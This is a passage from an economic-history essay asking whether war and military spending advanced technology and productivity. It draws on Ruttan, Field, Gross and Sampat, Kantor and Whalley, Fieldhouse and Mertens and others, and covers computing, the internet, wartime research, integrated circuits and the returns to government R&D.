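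The Cold War then provided most of the early demand. SAGE, a computer network for American air defence, at one point employed about 700 of the country's 1,200 programmers. The historian Paul Edwards estimates that computing in the United States would have come at least a decade later without the money and urgency of the war effort. Ruttan thinks the delay would have been longer, and wrote a timeline of how computing might have developed without the influence of the Second World War or the Cold War.

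| Step | Actual date | Ruttan's date without war |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial electronic computer | 1951 | 1960 |
| Minicomputer | about 1965 | 1980 |
| Microcomputer | about 1975 | 1983 |
| Computer for routing network messages | 1969 | 1992 |
| Web browser | 1990 | 2002 |
| Measurable effect of computers on TFP | about 1995 | 2010 |

The delays range from about 8 to 23 years. Ruttan calls the dates subjective, and they are probably too late. He imagines history without the military money but doesn't say what the taxpayers, engineers and universities would have done instead. Brauer points out that many of the talented people were already at universities when the armed forces hired them. If even some of those people had worked on civilian computers, the delays would have been shorter. Ruttan's best reply is that IBM was cautious and its main rival, Remington Rand, was short of money,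 so neither would have invested as much without government orders.

### The internet

The internet came out of the Cold War, so it is evidence about the threat of war, not about fighting. Only one of its ingredients was meant to help the United States withstand a nuclear exchange, though Cowen writes that this was the internet's original purpose. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, proposed breaking messages into small packets that could take different routes through a damaged network. A few years later Donald Davies, at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory, independently had the same idea because he wanted to make distant computers easier to use. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began running its own network, the ARPANET, in 1969, mainly so that researchers could share computers.

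ARPA's money was harder to replace than Baran's idea. According to The American Interest, AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, refused to operate the network because it feared competition for its existing business. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, together spent nearly $1 billion on what became the internet. Ruttan emailed chapters of his book to reviewers in 2004 and doubted that, without military support, he could have done so until at least a decade later.

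Brauer asks why the US government could not have given the work to the National Science Foundation from the start, since the foundation took over much of it in the 1980s. A civilian agency could build a network, as France did with Minitel, which gave millions of households messages, shopping and a telephone directory on a screen in the 1980s. But the state telephone company controlled Minitel, and it never became a worldwide network that anyone could build on. Without ARPA, people would probably still have had online services by the 1980s, though perhaps closed national ones. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a civilian physics laboratory near Geneva.

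### Inventions of 1870 to 1914

In the decades before 1914, private inventors and companies developed the telephone, electric light, the petrol car, the aeroplane and synthetic ammonia, largely without military funding. This suggests that large inventions do not need war. Armed forces often became customers later. The US Army ordered its first aeroplane from the Wright brothers more than four years after their first flight.

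Ruttan accepts that early development of electric power took place entirely in the private sector. In his lecture, he credits the electricity industry with close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. If that figure is even roughly right, much of the growth of the Golden Quarter came from a technology that owed its origins to neither war nor the state. This is strong evidence against premise 3 as a general explanation.

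Military money played some part in the background. Ruttan's book traces the mass production of interchangeable parts, which bicycle and car makers later used, to American government gun factories of the early nineteenth century. Brauer answers that Dutch shipbuilders and European clockmakers had used interchangeable parts earlier.

Later technologies may also have been too expensive for private inventors. Thomas Edison could raise money for a power station from investors who expected a profit within years, but no investor would have paid for the Manhattan Project. The decades before 1914 show that war isn't necessary for major inventions in general, but not whether the largest mid-century projects could have gone ahead without it.

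### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent example of a rapid government programme without a war. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed before then, took about four years.

As with penicillin, the ideas came before the emergency. Researchers had worked for decades on mRNA, the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines, and had already learned from related viruses how to stabilise the protein the vaccines needed to target. The American government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, much of it for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. This is the mechanism Ruttan describes, with a health emergency in place of an enemy. Some candidates failed. Merck abandoned both of its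 vaccines, and the German company CureVac withdrew its first after a disappointing trial.

The programme supports Baker's view that governments can do this without fighting a war, although army officers ran much of the American logistics and the Pentagon had given Moderna, another vaccine maker, a research grant in 2013. The programme also gives some support to Cowen, because the urgency did not last. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A threat that frightens voters seems to help a great deal, whether or not it is military.

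### Which claims the cases support

None of the five inventions supports the claim that war produced the idea. Scientists or engineers had the central idea of penicillin, the jet engine, fission and the digital computer before the fighting began, and a civilian laboratory came up with packet networks independently. Two American studies of the 1960s disagreed on this point partly because they covered different periods. Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study, examined the previous twenty years of research behind twenty weapons systems and found that most of it had a military motive. Ruttan reports that TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, went back much further and found that earlier science with no military purpose mattered more.

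The cases support the claims about timing and scale well. In all five, governments under military pressure spent money that private firms were unwilling or unable to spend at the time, and mass production or wide use came sooner as a result. The likely gain ranges from several years for penicillin to a decade or more for computers. Fission also supports the claim about direction, and computing may too, since secrecy and military requirements shaped its early development.

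These successes cannot show whether military spending speeds up technology on average, because they are famous for having worked. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Ruttan says the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, received several times the resources of the Manhattan Project. Two decades later, he could identify no major commercial technology that had come from it. Brauer's complaint about the choice of cases is also fair, because Ruttan left out the shipping container, the electron microscope and modern drugs. These owed much more to civilians, and the armed forces later found them useful.

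Suppose that armed forces back 100 large projects and six lead to important civilian technologies. If civilian agencies would have produced eight with the same money and scientists, military control led to two fewer; if they would have produced three, it led to three more. In either case, a historian studying the six successes would find military money behind all of them. To tell which case is true, researchers have to compare fields or places that received a lot of wartime money with similar ones that received little.

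## What the Second World War did to American research and productivity

Economists have studied the Second World War's effect on American technology by comparing fields, places and industries, and two of their results seem to conflict. The counties and technologies that received the most wartime research money later produced many more patents than the rest, but American factories were less efficient in 1948 than in 1941.

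### The wartime research contracts

Before 1940 the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared that public money would threaten their freedom. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT, and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund military research. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which mostly hired universities and companies to do the work, under more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in recent prices. At the wartime peak the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the height of the Cold War.

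Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat collected the records of these contracts for *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They divided American patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then compared clusters with high shares to those with low shares in every year from 1930 to 1970.

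Gross and Sampat found no sign that the places the OSRD funded were already pulling ahead before the war, even though it looked for strong laboratories. Clusters that later received a lot of money had more patents in the 1930s, but the number was growing no faster than elsewhere. Patenting in these clusters jumped during the war, fell back when the contracts ended, and then climbed for more than two decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than unfunded ones, after adjusting for each cluster's starting level. In Middlesex County, which had the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, dropped almost to their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times their prewar number.

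The gains were about as large in clusters that received little public money after the war, so continued government spending doesn't explain them. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions don't explain them either, and the wartime contractors account for only a small part of the gains. Most of the extra patents came from other firms, including new ones and some that moved in from other places or fields. Gross and Sampat conclude that the war gathered enough skilled people and companies in certain places to attract more.

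Their method measures gaps between clusters, which can widen without any increase in the total. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year, and government funding for one draws away research worth 20 patents from the other. The funded cluster then produces 120 patents and the other 80, a gap of 50 per cent, but the total is still 200. Some research probably did shift this way, because patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding. The gains were also confined to counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patenting in the 1930s, so the war strengthened existing research centres and did little to create new ones.

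Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies with the most OSRD funding had grown over 50 per cent more than British and French patenting in them, relative to fields with no funding. This is good evidence that American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence about how far wartime research caused the shift, since Britain had a large radar programme of its own and Germany occupied France for four years. The comparison also can't show whether Americans invented more overall, because it measures some fields against others within each country. The result would be the same if American patenting in every field had been half as high after the war.

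### Factory productivity from 1941 to 1948

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the economic historian Alexander Field estimates that TFP in American manufacturing rose by 3.05 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.40 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, a total fall of about 9 per cent. Output grew between 1941 and 1948, but the combined quantity of labour and capital grew faster.

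He chose 1941 and 1948 because the economy was largely on a peacetime footing in both years. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had spent barely 5 per cent of its 1940 to 1945 defence total, and by 1948 factories had gone back to making civilian goods.

An earlier paper of his, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), gives the other figures needed for the calculation. Manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948 and labour by 1.94 per cent. Capital, on his later estimate, grew by 6.75 per cent. With the usual weights:

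TFP growth = 1.98 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 1.94 ≈ −1.4

Labour accounts for about 1.4 points of output growth, which leaves roughly 0.6 points. Capital growth should have added about 2.0 points, so TFP must have fallen by about 1.4 per cent a year.

The size of the fall in TFP depends heavily on which capital is counted. In 2018 Field counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90 per cent a year, and found that TFP fell by just 0.55 per cent. The later estimate adds government-owned plants and machines. Including them raises the figure for the manufacturing capital stock by about half in 1944 and about a third in 1948. Many of these machines could make only one product, and firms scrapped most of them after the war. If the government's plant was worth little by 1948, the steeper fall in the later estimate reflects wasted machinery more than lost know-how.

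Output per hour is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the capital figure. In manufacturing, it grew by 3.2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. So even if TFP didn't fall, labour productivity in manufacturing almost stopped growing.

### Why factories became less efficient

Field's main explanation is that the war forced factories to change products suddenly and then change back. Car makers stopped building civilian vehicles in February 1942 and didn't start again until October 1945. Changing products can sharply reduce output even in peacetime. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, gives the example of Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A, when output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Wartime firms also ran short of materials.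 Japan's conquests cut off nearly all of America's natural rubber, and German submarines stopped most of the tankers that supplied the East Coast with oil. Firms hoarded what they could get, which made the shortages worse and left production lines idle.

These problems explain low productivity in 1942 or 1945 better than in 1948, since Ford had sold a million Model As by early 1929. Field therefore adds a second explanation, that most of what workers and managers learned during the war applied only to goods that the country soon stopped making. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948. American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, and nobody has needed ships in such numbers since. Firms also lost years of practice at making civilian goods.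 Design work on new cars, for example, stopped for thirty months.

### The price of a bomber

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), Field also estimates that TFP fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. These wartime figures are much less certain, because about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price.

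Heavy bombers illustrate the difficulty. On average, a B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. The B-29 flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin, but nobody can say exactly how much better it was. Suppose a factory builds 300 B-24s in one year and, with the same workers and machines, 100 B-29s in the next. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, output hasn't changed, but if it is worth only two, output and productivity have both fallen by a third.

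Government statisticians during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat, in effect treating the B-29's whole extra cost as better quality. Field uses the prices of consumer goods instead, and admits that this is questionable for munitions. Using the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production to measure productivity would be circular, because by 1944 more than half of the index was calculated from hours worked, marked up by an assumed rise in productivity. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of the problem, because munitions were a small part of output in both years.

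Studies of individual products seem to contradict Field. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer examined hundreds of American military products and found that costs fell as production went on. They attribute about half of the fall to experience making the product and half to a general improvement over time. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), Ethan Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants became more productive when the government ordered more from them. Officials may have sent orders to the plants that were improving fastest, so he used changes in demand that came from military strategy, such as a shift from fighters to bombers. On average, each extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent.

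These results are compatible with a fall in productivity across manufacturing. Workers building B-24s get faster every month, but when the plant switches to B-29s, they have to start again on a new and more difficult aircraft. Costs can therefore fall on every production line in almost every month while the sector as a whole ends up less efficient than when it started.

Field has a harder time explaining Ilzetzki's finding that plants with large wartime output patented more in the following decade, provided they had been working close to full capacity. This suggests that some of the learning lasted beyond wartime production, at least in aircraft. But patents don't measure efficiency, and evidence from one industry can't show what happened in the rest of manufacturing.

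### Gordon's case for the war

Robert Gordon takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the mid-century leap in American productivity. Under wartime pressure, he says, firms found more efficient ways to produce. In a passage that Field quotes, he says the gains lasted because "people do not forget." By his account, firms kept using the new methods when they went back to making civilian goods.

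His main statistical evidence is that TFP in the whole economy grew almost twice as fast in the 1940s as in the 1930s. In a 2018 paper, Field recalculates the comparison in steps.

| Estimate of whole-economy TFP growth, % a year | 1930s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon (1930–40 and 1940–50) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field (1929–41 and 1941–48) | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Field, adjusting 1941 for unemployment | 3.3 | 1.8 |
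| Field, also using Gordon's measure of capital | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Gordon measures growth from one census year to the next. But in 1940 unemployment was still close to 15 per cent, and idle factories lower TFP, so dividing the decades there understates growth in the 1930s and overstates it in the 1940s. Using Field's years with Gordon's measure of capital removes most of the gap between the two decades, with TFP growing by about 2.3 per cent a year in the 1930s and 2.5 per cent in the 1940s. Field's measure of capital, which leaves out several of Gordon's adjustments, removes the rest.

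Most of the gap in Field's own estimates comes from his next step, an adjustment for unemployment, which was still 9.9 per cent in 1941, compared with 3.8 per cent in 1948. From more than a century of data, Field estimates that each percentage point of unemployment lowers TFP by about 1 per cent, so he raises the 1941 level by 6 per cent. Some adjustment is reasonable, but its size is debatable. It would be smaller with another unemployment series, which counts people on government relief projects as employed. The figures are therefore strong evidence against a wartime leap in productivity, but only moderate evidence that productivity grew much faster in the 1930s.

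In his review of Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2016) accepts that total factor productivity (TFP) growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but finds the claim of a war-driven leap in the 1940s "not persuasive". According to Field, Gordon remains sceptical of this criticism.

Economy-wide TFP still rose between 1941 and 1948 on every estimate in the table. The largest gains were in wholesale and retail trade, railways, and electricity and gas, which had to manage with little new equipment during the war. Gordon may be right that people remember what they learn in a crisis, but the productivity figures support this better for railway managers and shopkeepers than for shipbuilders.

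### What was already in place by 1941

Field thinks the foundations of the postwar boom were mostly in place before Pearl Harbor. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), he calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Factories finished replacing central engines and overhead belts with small electric motors, which let engineers redesign the whole building. Governments built highways, bridges, dams and hundreds of airports. Companies hired more scientists even in the worst years of the Depression, and research employment rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940.

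The Depression probably closed many of the least efficient factories, which may account for some of the rise in productivity, because closing them raises the average without any new technology. But closures don't easily explain the growth in research staff. Field's dates also fit the break that Philippon places around 1930, and such an early start is a serious problem for premise 3.

### How both findings can hold

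Gross and Sampat measure where Americans did research and in which subjects. Field measures how efficiently factories turned labour and machines into goods. The same county could have a productive radar laboratory and an inefficient bomber plant.

The two studies also cover different years. The largest patent gains came in the 1950s and 1960s, so Field's comparison, which ends in 1948, would miss any effect they had on productivity. He replies that manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.49 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973, about half the rate of the 1930s. But electronics could have progressed rapidly without raising that average much. An industry that makes up 4 per cent of manufacturing and whose TFP grows by 10 per cent a year adds only 0.4 points to the sector's annual TFP growth.

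Wartime research could also have affected later technology in ways that neither study counts. Rockoff suggests, plausibly but with very little evidence, that success in the war made American engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for research. His example is his own father, a chemist at a rubber company, who filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year from 1934 to 1941, 0.5 a year during the war and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything specific that his father had learned in the war. Rockoff thinks the company's growth was probably the main reason for the increase, but he remembers his father's pride in the wartime work.

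### Invention without the war

Neither study estimates how much Americans would have invented without the war. Gross and Sampat can say only that funded fields and places gained relative to the others. Field assumes that manufacturing TFP would have kept growing as it did in the 1930s, reaching about 24 per cent above its 1941 level by 1948. That assumption is probably too generous, since TFP growth in manufacturing had already slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

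Research would have kept growing without the war. Research employment grew by about 12 per cent a year between 1927 and 1940, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 49,000 by 1945. The war also took scientists away from other work. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD projects had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. Any discoveries they would otherwise have made should be subtracted from the war's contribution to research.

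Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents gives a rough idea of the total. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field points out that the count peaks in the 1930s and dips noticeably during the war. Secrecy may exaggerate the dip, because the government held back patents on many military inventions. But Bush himself thought wartime technology had used up basic scientific knowledge faster than anyone was adding to it.

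The war clearly advanced knowledge in some fields. According to a 1946 history of the radar laboratory, published by MIT, the field made 25 years' worth of progress in five years, though this was the laboratory's assessment of its own work. In other fields, the war caused delay. Commercial television debuted in the United States at the New York World's Fair in 1939, but the government banned the production of television sets from April 1942 to August 1945.

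## The space race and government research spending since 1945

The American government kept funding research after its wartime contracts ended, and it spent most heavily during the space race. According to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the government's science statistics agency, NCSES, federal spending on research and development peaked at 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63 per cent, about a third of that share, by 2024.

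The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress set up NASA the next year, and in May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. In *Moonshot*, a draft study of the space race's economic effects, Kantor and Whalley (2023) put NASA's budget at about $7 billion in 1961 and $51 billion in 1966, both in 2021 dollars. In the mid-1960s NASA received over 0.7 per cent of GDP. Not all of that paid for research, but it is a larger share of GDP than the government now spends on all research.

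According to *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), much of the decline in public research funding since the late 1960s came from Congress cutting back NASA after the Moon landing and military research after the armed forces had deployed their nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. Companies more than made up the difference, raising their research spending from below 1 per cent of GDP throughout the 1960s to 2.54 per cent in 2024. The United States therefore spends a larger share of its income on research than it did in 1964, and the decline in public funding can explain slower progress only if public research does something that private research doesn't.

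These figures undermine Hanlon's claim that public research spending had kept rising in both real and relative terms, which was his reason for ruling out a lack of public money. He was largely right about real terms. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) puts American federal research spending at $78 billion in 1960 and $148 billion in 2020, adjusted for inflation. Research spending in the government and university laboratories of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, also grew for three decades before levelling off in 2010 and falling in 2014, according to *World study sees warning signs for future R&D spending* (2016), from the news site Science|Business.

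Hanlon was wrong about relative spending, at least for the United States, where federal research funding has fallen by two-thirds as a share of GDP. Dyèvre finds similar declines in many other countries over the past 40 years, and the OECD reports that government research budgets have recently fallen again. So Hanlon dismissed this explanation too quickly.

### The first buyers of integrated circuits

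The integrated circuit, or chip, is the best-known example of a technology that the space race and the Cold War helped along. It holds several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments announced its first version in 1959, and Fairchild Semiconductor began selling a more practical one in 1961. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, few civilians wanted the first chips because they were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the separate parts. But they were small and used little power, which mattered enough in a missile or spacecraft to justify the price.

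*Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) traces the price of chips through the records of the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance computer. In 1959 the laboratory arranged to buy 64 chips from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, with navy money. Workers had to wire each one by hand, and the company didn't deliver them until 1962. That year the laboratory ordered 100 chips from Fairchild at $43.50 each and received them within days. NASA then agreed to use chips in the Apollo computer, and suppliers sold nearly 200,000 for the first version at an average of $20 to $30 each.

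The largest fall in price, from $1,000 to $43.50, came before Apollo bought in bulk and resulted from Fairchild's better design, which put the wiring on the chip itself. Apollo's orders affected production more than price. In 1963 the project took 60 per cent of all the chips made in the United States, and Fairchild couldn't keep up because long heating in a very hot furnace damaged the silicon. A technician suggested a method that engineers had recently developed for transistors, and the proportion of usable chips rose more than 25-fold. Fairchild might have made this improvement for civilian customers too, but it had hardly any in 1963.

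In 1962 Texas Instruments won an air force contract to design 22 chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. By 1965 the missile programme was buying more chips than Apollo. FedTech (2018) quotes a researcher who credits the decisions to buy chips for Apollo and Minuteman II with moving chips into large-scale production.

Both programmes also needed reliable chips. NASA made the MIT laboratory test them rigorously and inspect the suppliers' factories. Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design, used a single type of logic chip throughout because testing one type in large numbers gave better estimates of its failure rate, even though this wasted many of the transistors. By 1964 the chips in one Apollo computer had run for a combined 19 million hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the machine. The finished computers flew on nine lunar and five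 Earth-orbital missions without failing. Rival computer makers had called the choice of chips reckless, but Apollo gave civilian buyers good evidence that the chips were reliable.

The civilian market grew quickly, as the table shows. The first two columns of sales come from History of Computer Communications, an online history that takes them from a study by the economist Richard Nelson.

| Year | All chip sales, $ million | To the federal government | To everyone else |
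|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 |

The government's share fell from 100 to 37 per cent in six years even though its purchases kept rising. Ruttan described this process. Civilian demand developed so soon that chips would probably have found a market without Apollo and Minuteman, though perhaps a few years later. By the mid-1960s one computer company, Burroughs, was planning to buy 20 million chips from Fairchild, and the leading manufacturers had lost interest in Apollo's small and demanding orders.

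The chips were also a tiny part of the cost of the space race. All federal purchases in the table add up to about $400 million, or 7 per cent of what NASA spent in 1966 alone, so the government could have created a chip industry without going to the Moon.

### NASA's contractors and their neighbours

One successful technology can't show whether the whole programme made the economy more productive. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley looked for wider benefits in American manufacturing. Their main difficulty was that NASA chose contractors that already had promising technology. Those firms might have grown quickly anyway, so comparing them with other firms could overstate NASA's effect.

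Kantor and Whalley solved this problem by defining space technology from CIA reports on the Soviet program rather than from NASA's choices. The CIA wrote the reports in secret after Sputnik and has since declassified them. Kantor and Whalley used them to list the technologies a country needed to reach space, then searched for these in American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties had the relevant skills before anyone had planned a Moon landing. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before the space race, the industries with relevant skills had grown at about the same rate as the others.

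Afterwards those industries grew much faster. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the extra growth at 35 to 50 per cent in employment, capital and value added (what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms). But he and Whalley found no measurable spillovers (benefits to firms other than those doing or paying for the research). Other industries in the same counties didn't grow faster, and neither did neighbouring counties. The contractors themselves got bigger but not much more productive.

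They also estimated that each extra dollar for NASA's contractors added about 30 cents to local output, a multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with multipliers of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The effect was not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, even though new technologies often take decades to raise output.

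Earlier drafts reported larger effects. In July 2023 Kantor and Whalley put the multiplier at 1.6, close to the estimates they cited for ordinary government spending, and called the effects on space industries "meaningful". The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025), puts the multiplier at 0.3 and calls the effects "only modest". Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since the same economists got both from the same episode. Their finding of no local spillovers is firmer, because it also appeared in the draft.

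Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme sped up and combined existing ideas but didn't necessarily add to knowledge. This fits the makeup of NASA's workforce in 1965, when private contractors employed about nine-tenths of the people working for it and universities only 1.7 per cent. In surveys soon after the Moon landing, space scientists also described NASA's role in developing technology as mostly incremental.

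The study could still have missed important benefits. It covers only contractors' work in manufacturing, so it leaves out NASA's own research centres, its university grants and any gains in services or in other countries. A comparison between counties also can't easily detect a benefit that reaches all of them. Suppose that Apollo's orders made chips cheaper and that cheap chips raised productivity by 2 per cent everywhere. Counties with and without NASA contractors would gain equally, so the measured effect would be zero. Kantor and Whalley modelled how trade and migration spread the effects between places and found little difference between local and national results, but their estimates would probably still exclude the benefits of knowledge that is equally available everywhere.

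### Studies of the whole economy

National studies can capture benefits that reach every county, but they rely on a single country's history. In a study revised in December 2025, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens examined budgets from 1947 to 2019 for the five agencies that fund about 90 per cent of federal research. They found 257 large changes in funding and used budget papers, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to identify the reason for each. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the rest had a specific long-term purpose, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or fighting cancer, so economic growth is less likely to have caused them.

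They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each change. When Congress increases funding for non-defence research, TFP barely moves for several years, then climbs slowly, and is clearly higher 8 to 15 years after the vote. Part of the delay is administrative, since spending takes about six years to peak. State and local governments also tend to build more schools, roads and water systems after these increases. After allowing for that construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of government research raises TFP by about 0.11 per cent.

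That sounds small, but the stock of research outside defence is small too. It averages about 4 per cent of GDP, and all government research averages between 6 and 7 per cent. They work out the return roughly as follows:

return = effect on output ÷ cost = 0.11% of GDP ÷ (1% × 6% of GDP) ≈ 1.8

In an economy that produces $100 a year and has a $6 stock of government research, adding 1 per cent to the stock costs 6 cents. If the addition raises output by 11 cents a year, the annual return is about 180 per cent, before subtracting the roughly 16 per cent of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. The study's reliable estimates range from 140 to 210 per cent. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office estimates the return on public infrastructure at about 12 per cent.

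Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that government research outside defence accounts for about a fifth of American TFP growth since the Second World War. Their results for defence research are inconclusive, with estimates that are sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and too imprecise to establish even the direction of the effect. This is a reason to doubt that military research contributes to growth, but it isn't evidence that the effect is zero.

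Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, are more favourable to military spending. They used 125 years of American data and found that military build-ups raise output and productivity in the long run. They attribute this to a shift in public spending towards research. In a 2022 draft, they reported that at first the government buys more of everything and productivity falls, much as Field found for factories in the Second World War. After ten to fifteen years, research is the only category of public spending that is still clearly higher, and by then productivity is rising.

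They also found that public research raises output when no war is involved. If they are right, war helps mainly because it leads governments to pay for research, and a government could get the same benefit by paying for it in peacetime, as Baker argued against Cowen. The long period they study has the advantage of including both world wars, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens begin in 1948. But it contains only a few very large build-ups, and each coincided with other upheavals that could have affected later growth.

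Arnaud Dyèvre studied individual companies instead. He matched firms listed on American stock exchanges to their patents between 1950 and 2020, and used the patents to work out which federal agencies' technology was most like each firm's. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, should benefit more from a rise in NASA's budget than a drug company. After an agency's funding rose, the firms close to it became more productive, patented more and spent more on their own research, with small firms gaining most. When he put these results into a model of the whole economy, the decline in public research explained about a third of the slowdown in American TFP growth.

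The one-third figure is less secure than the finding that firms benefit. In the earlier version, Dyèvre estimated that 1 per cent more exposure to public research raised a firm's productivity by 0.14 to 0.21 per cent. *Public vs. private R&D* (Dyèvre, 2025) reports that a 1 per cent increase in publicly funded patents raises it by only 0.025 per cent. The two measures aren't identical, but the underlying estimate became several times smaller and the conclusion of about one-third stayed the same. That figure must therefore depend a good deal on the model's other assumptions, including that governments concentrate on breakthroughs and firms on applications.

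Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research across OECD countries. According to Clancy's literature review, *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they estimate that a permanent 1 per cent increase in an industry's defence research raises that industry's productivity by about 0.08 per cent in the long run. This is less than Fieldhouse and Mertens find for research outside defence. Clancy adds that countries that raise defence research often raise other research too, and that Moretti and his colleagues don't separate the two, so some of the gain may come from civilian programmes.

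Some older studies found little or no benefit from government research. The Cato Institute (2021) cites a 1998 CBO review, which reported low or non-existent returns to federal research, and a 2003 OECD study whose results suggested that public research displaces private research. The OECD itself called those results surprising and said they needed qualification. The CBO has since changed its view, and Fieldhouse and Mertens report that in 2025 it valued a dollar invested in non-defence research at $7.60 of future GDP, close to their own figure of $7.43. They also find that private research rises slightly after public research does, by up to 20 cents for each federal dollar. The older findings are a reminder that estimates vary with the method, but the recent studies do more to separate cause from coincidence.

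### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because Kantor and Whalley measure gains near the firms that received the money, while Fieldhouse and Mertens measure gains across the American economy. Both can be right if most of the benefits of research occur far from where the research is done.

The kind of research also matters. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind, and a single discovery, such as how cells divide, can be useful to hundreds of firms. Development turns existing knowledge into products, so its results can be much narrower in use. The final tests of a particular missile, for example, are useful mainly to its builder. On average, basic research makes up 34% of federal research and development spending outside defence and 6% of companies' spending. When Congress raises defence research spending, up to 66% of the increase goes to development.

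Dyèvre's patent records support this explanation. Publicly funded patents cite scientific papers nearly four times as often as privately funded ones, and they are 19 per cent more likely to open a new class of technology, after adjusting for money spent and the inventors' productivity. According to London Business School, where Surico works, another of his studies found a similar pattern across agencies, with the largest productivity gains coming from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation rather than the Pentagon.

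The armed forces classify much of their research, which limits what civilians can learn from it, whereas NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices that help companies use their results. A military technology may reach civilians eventually, but perhaps too late to show up in these studies. A study that followed the economy for 15 years after ARPA started its network in 1969 would have ended before the World Wide Web existed and found almost no benefit from the research that led to the internet.

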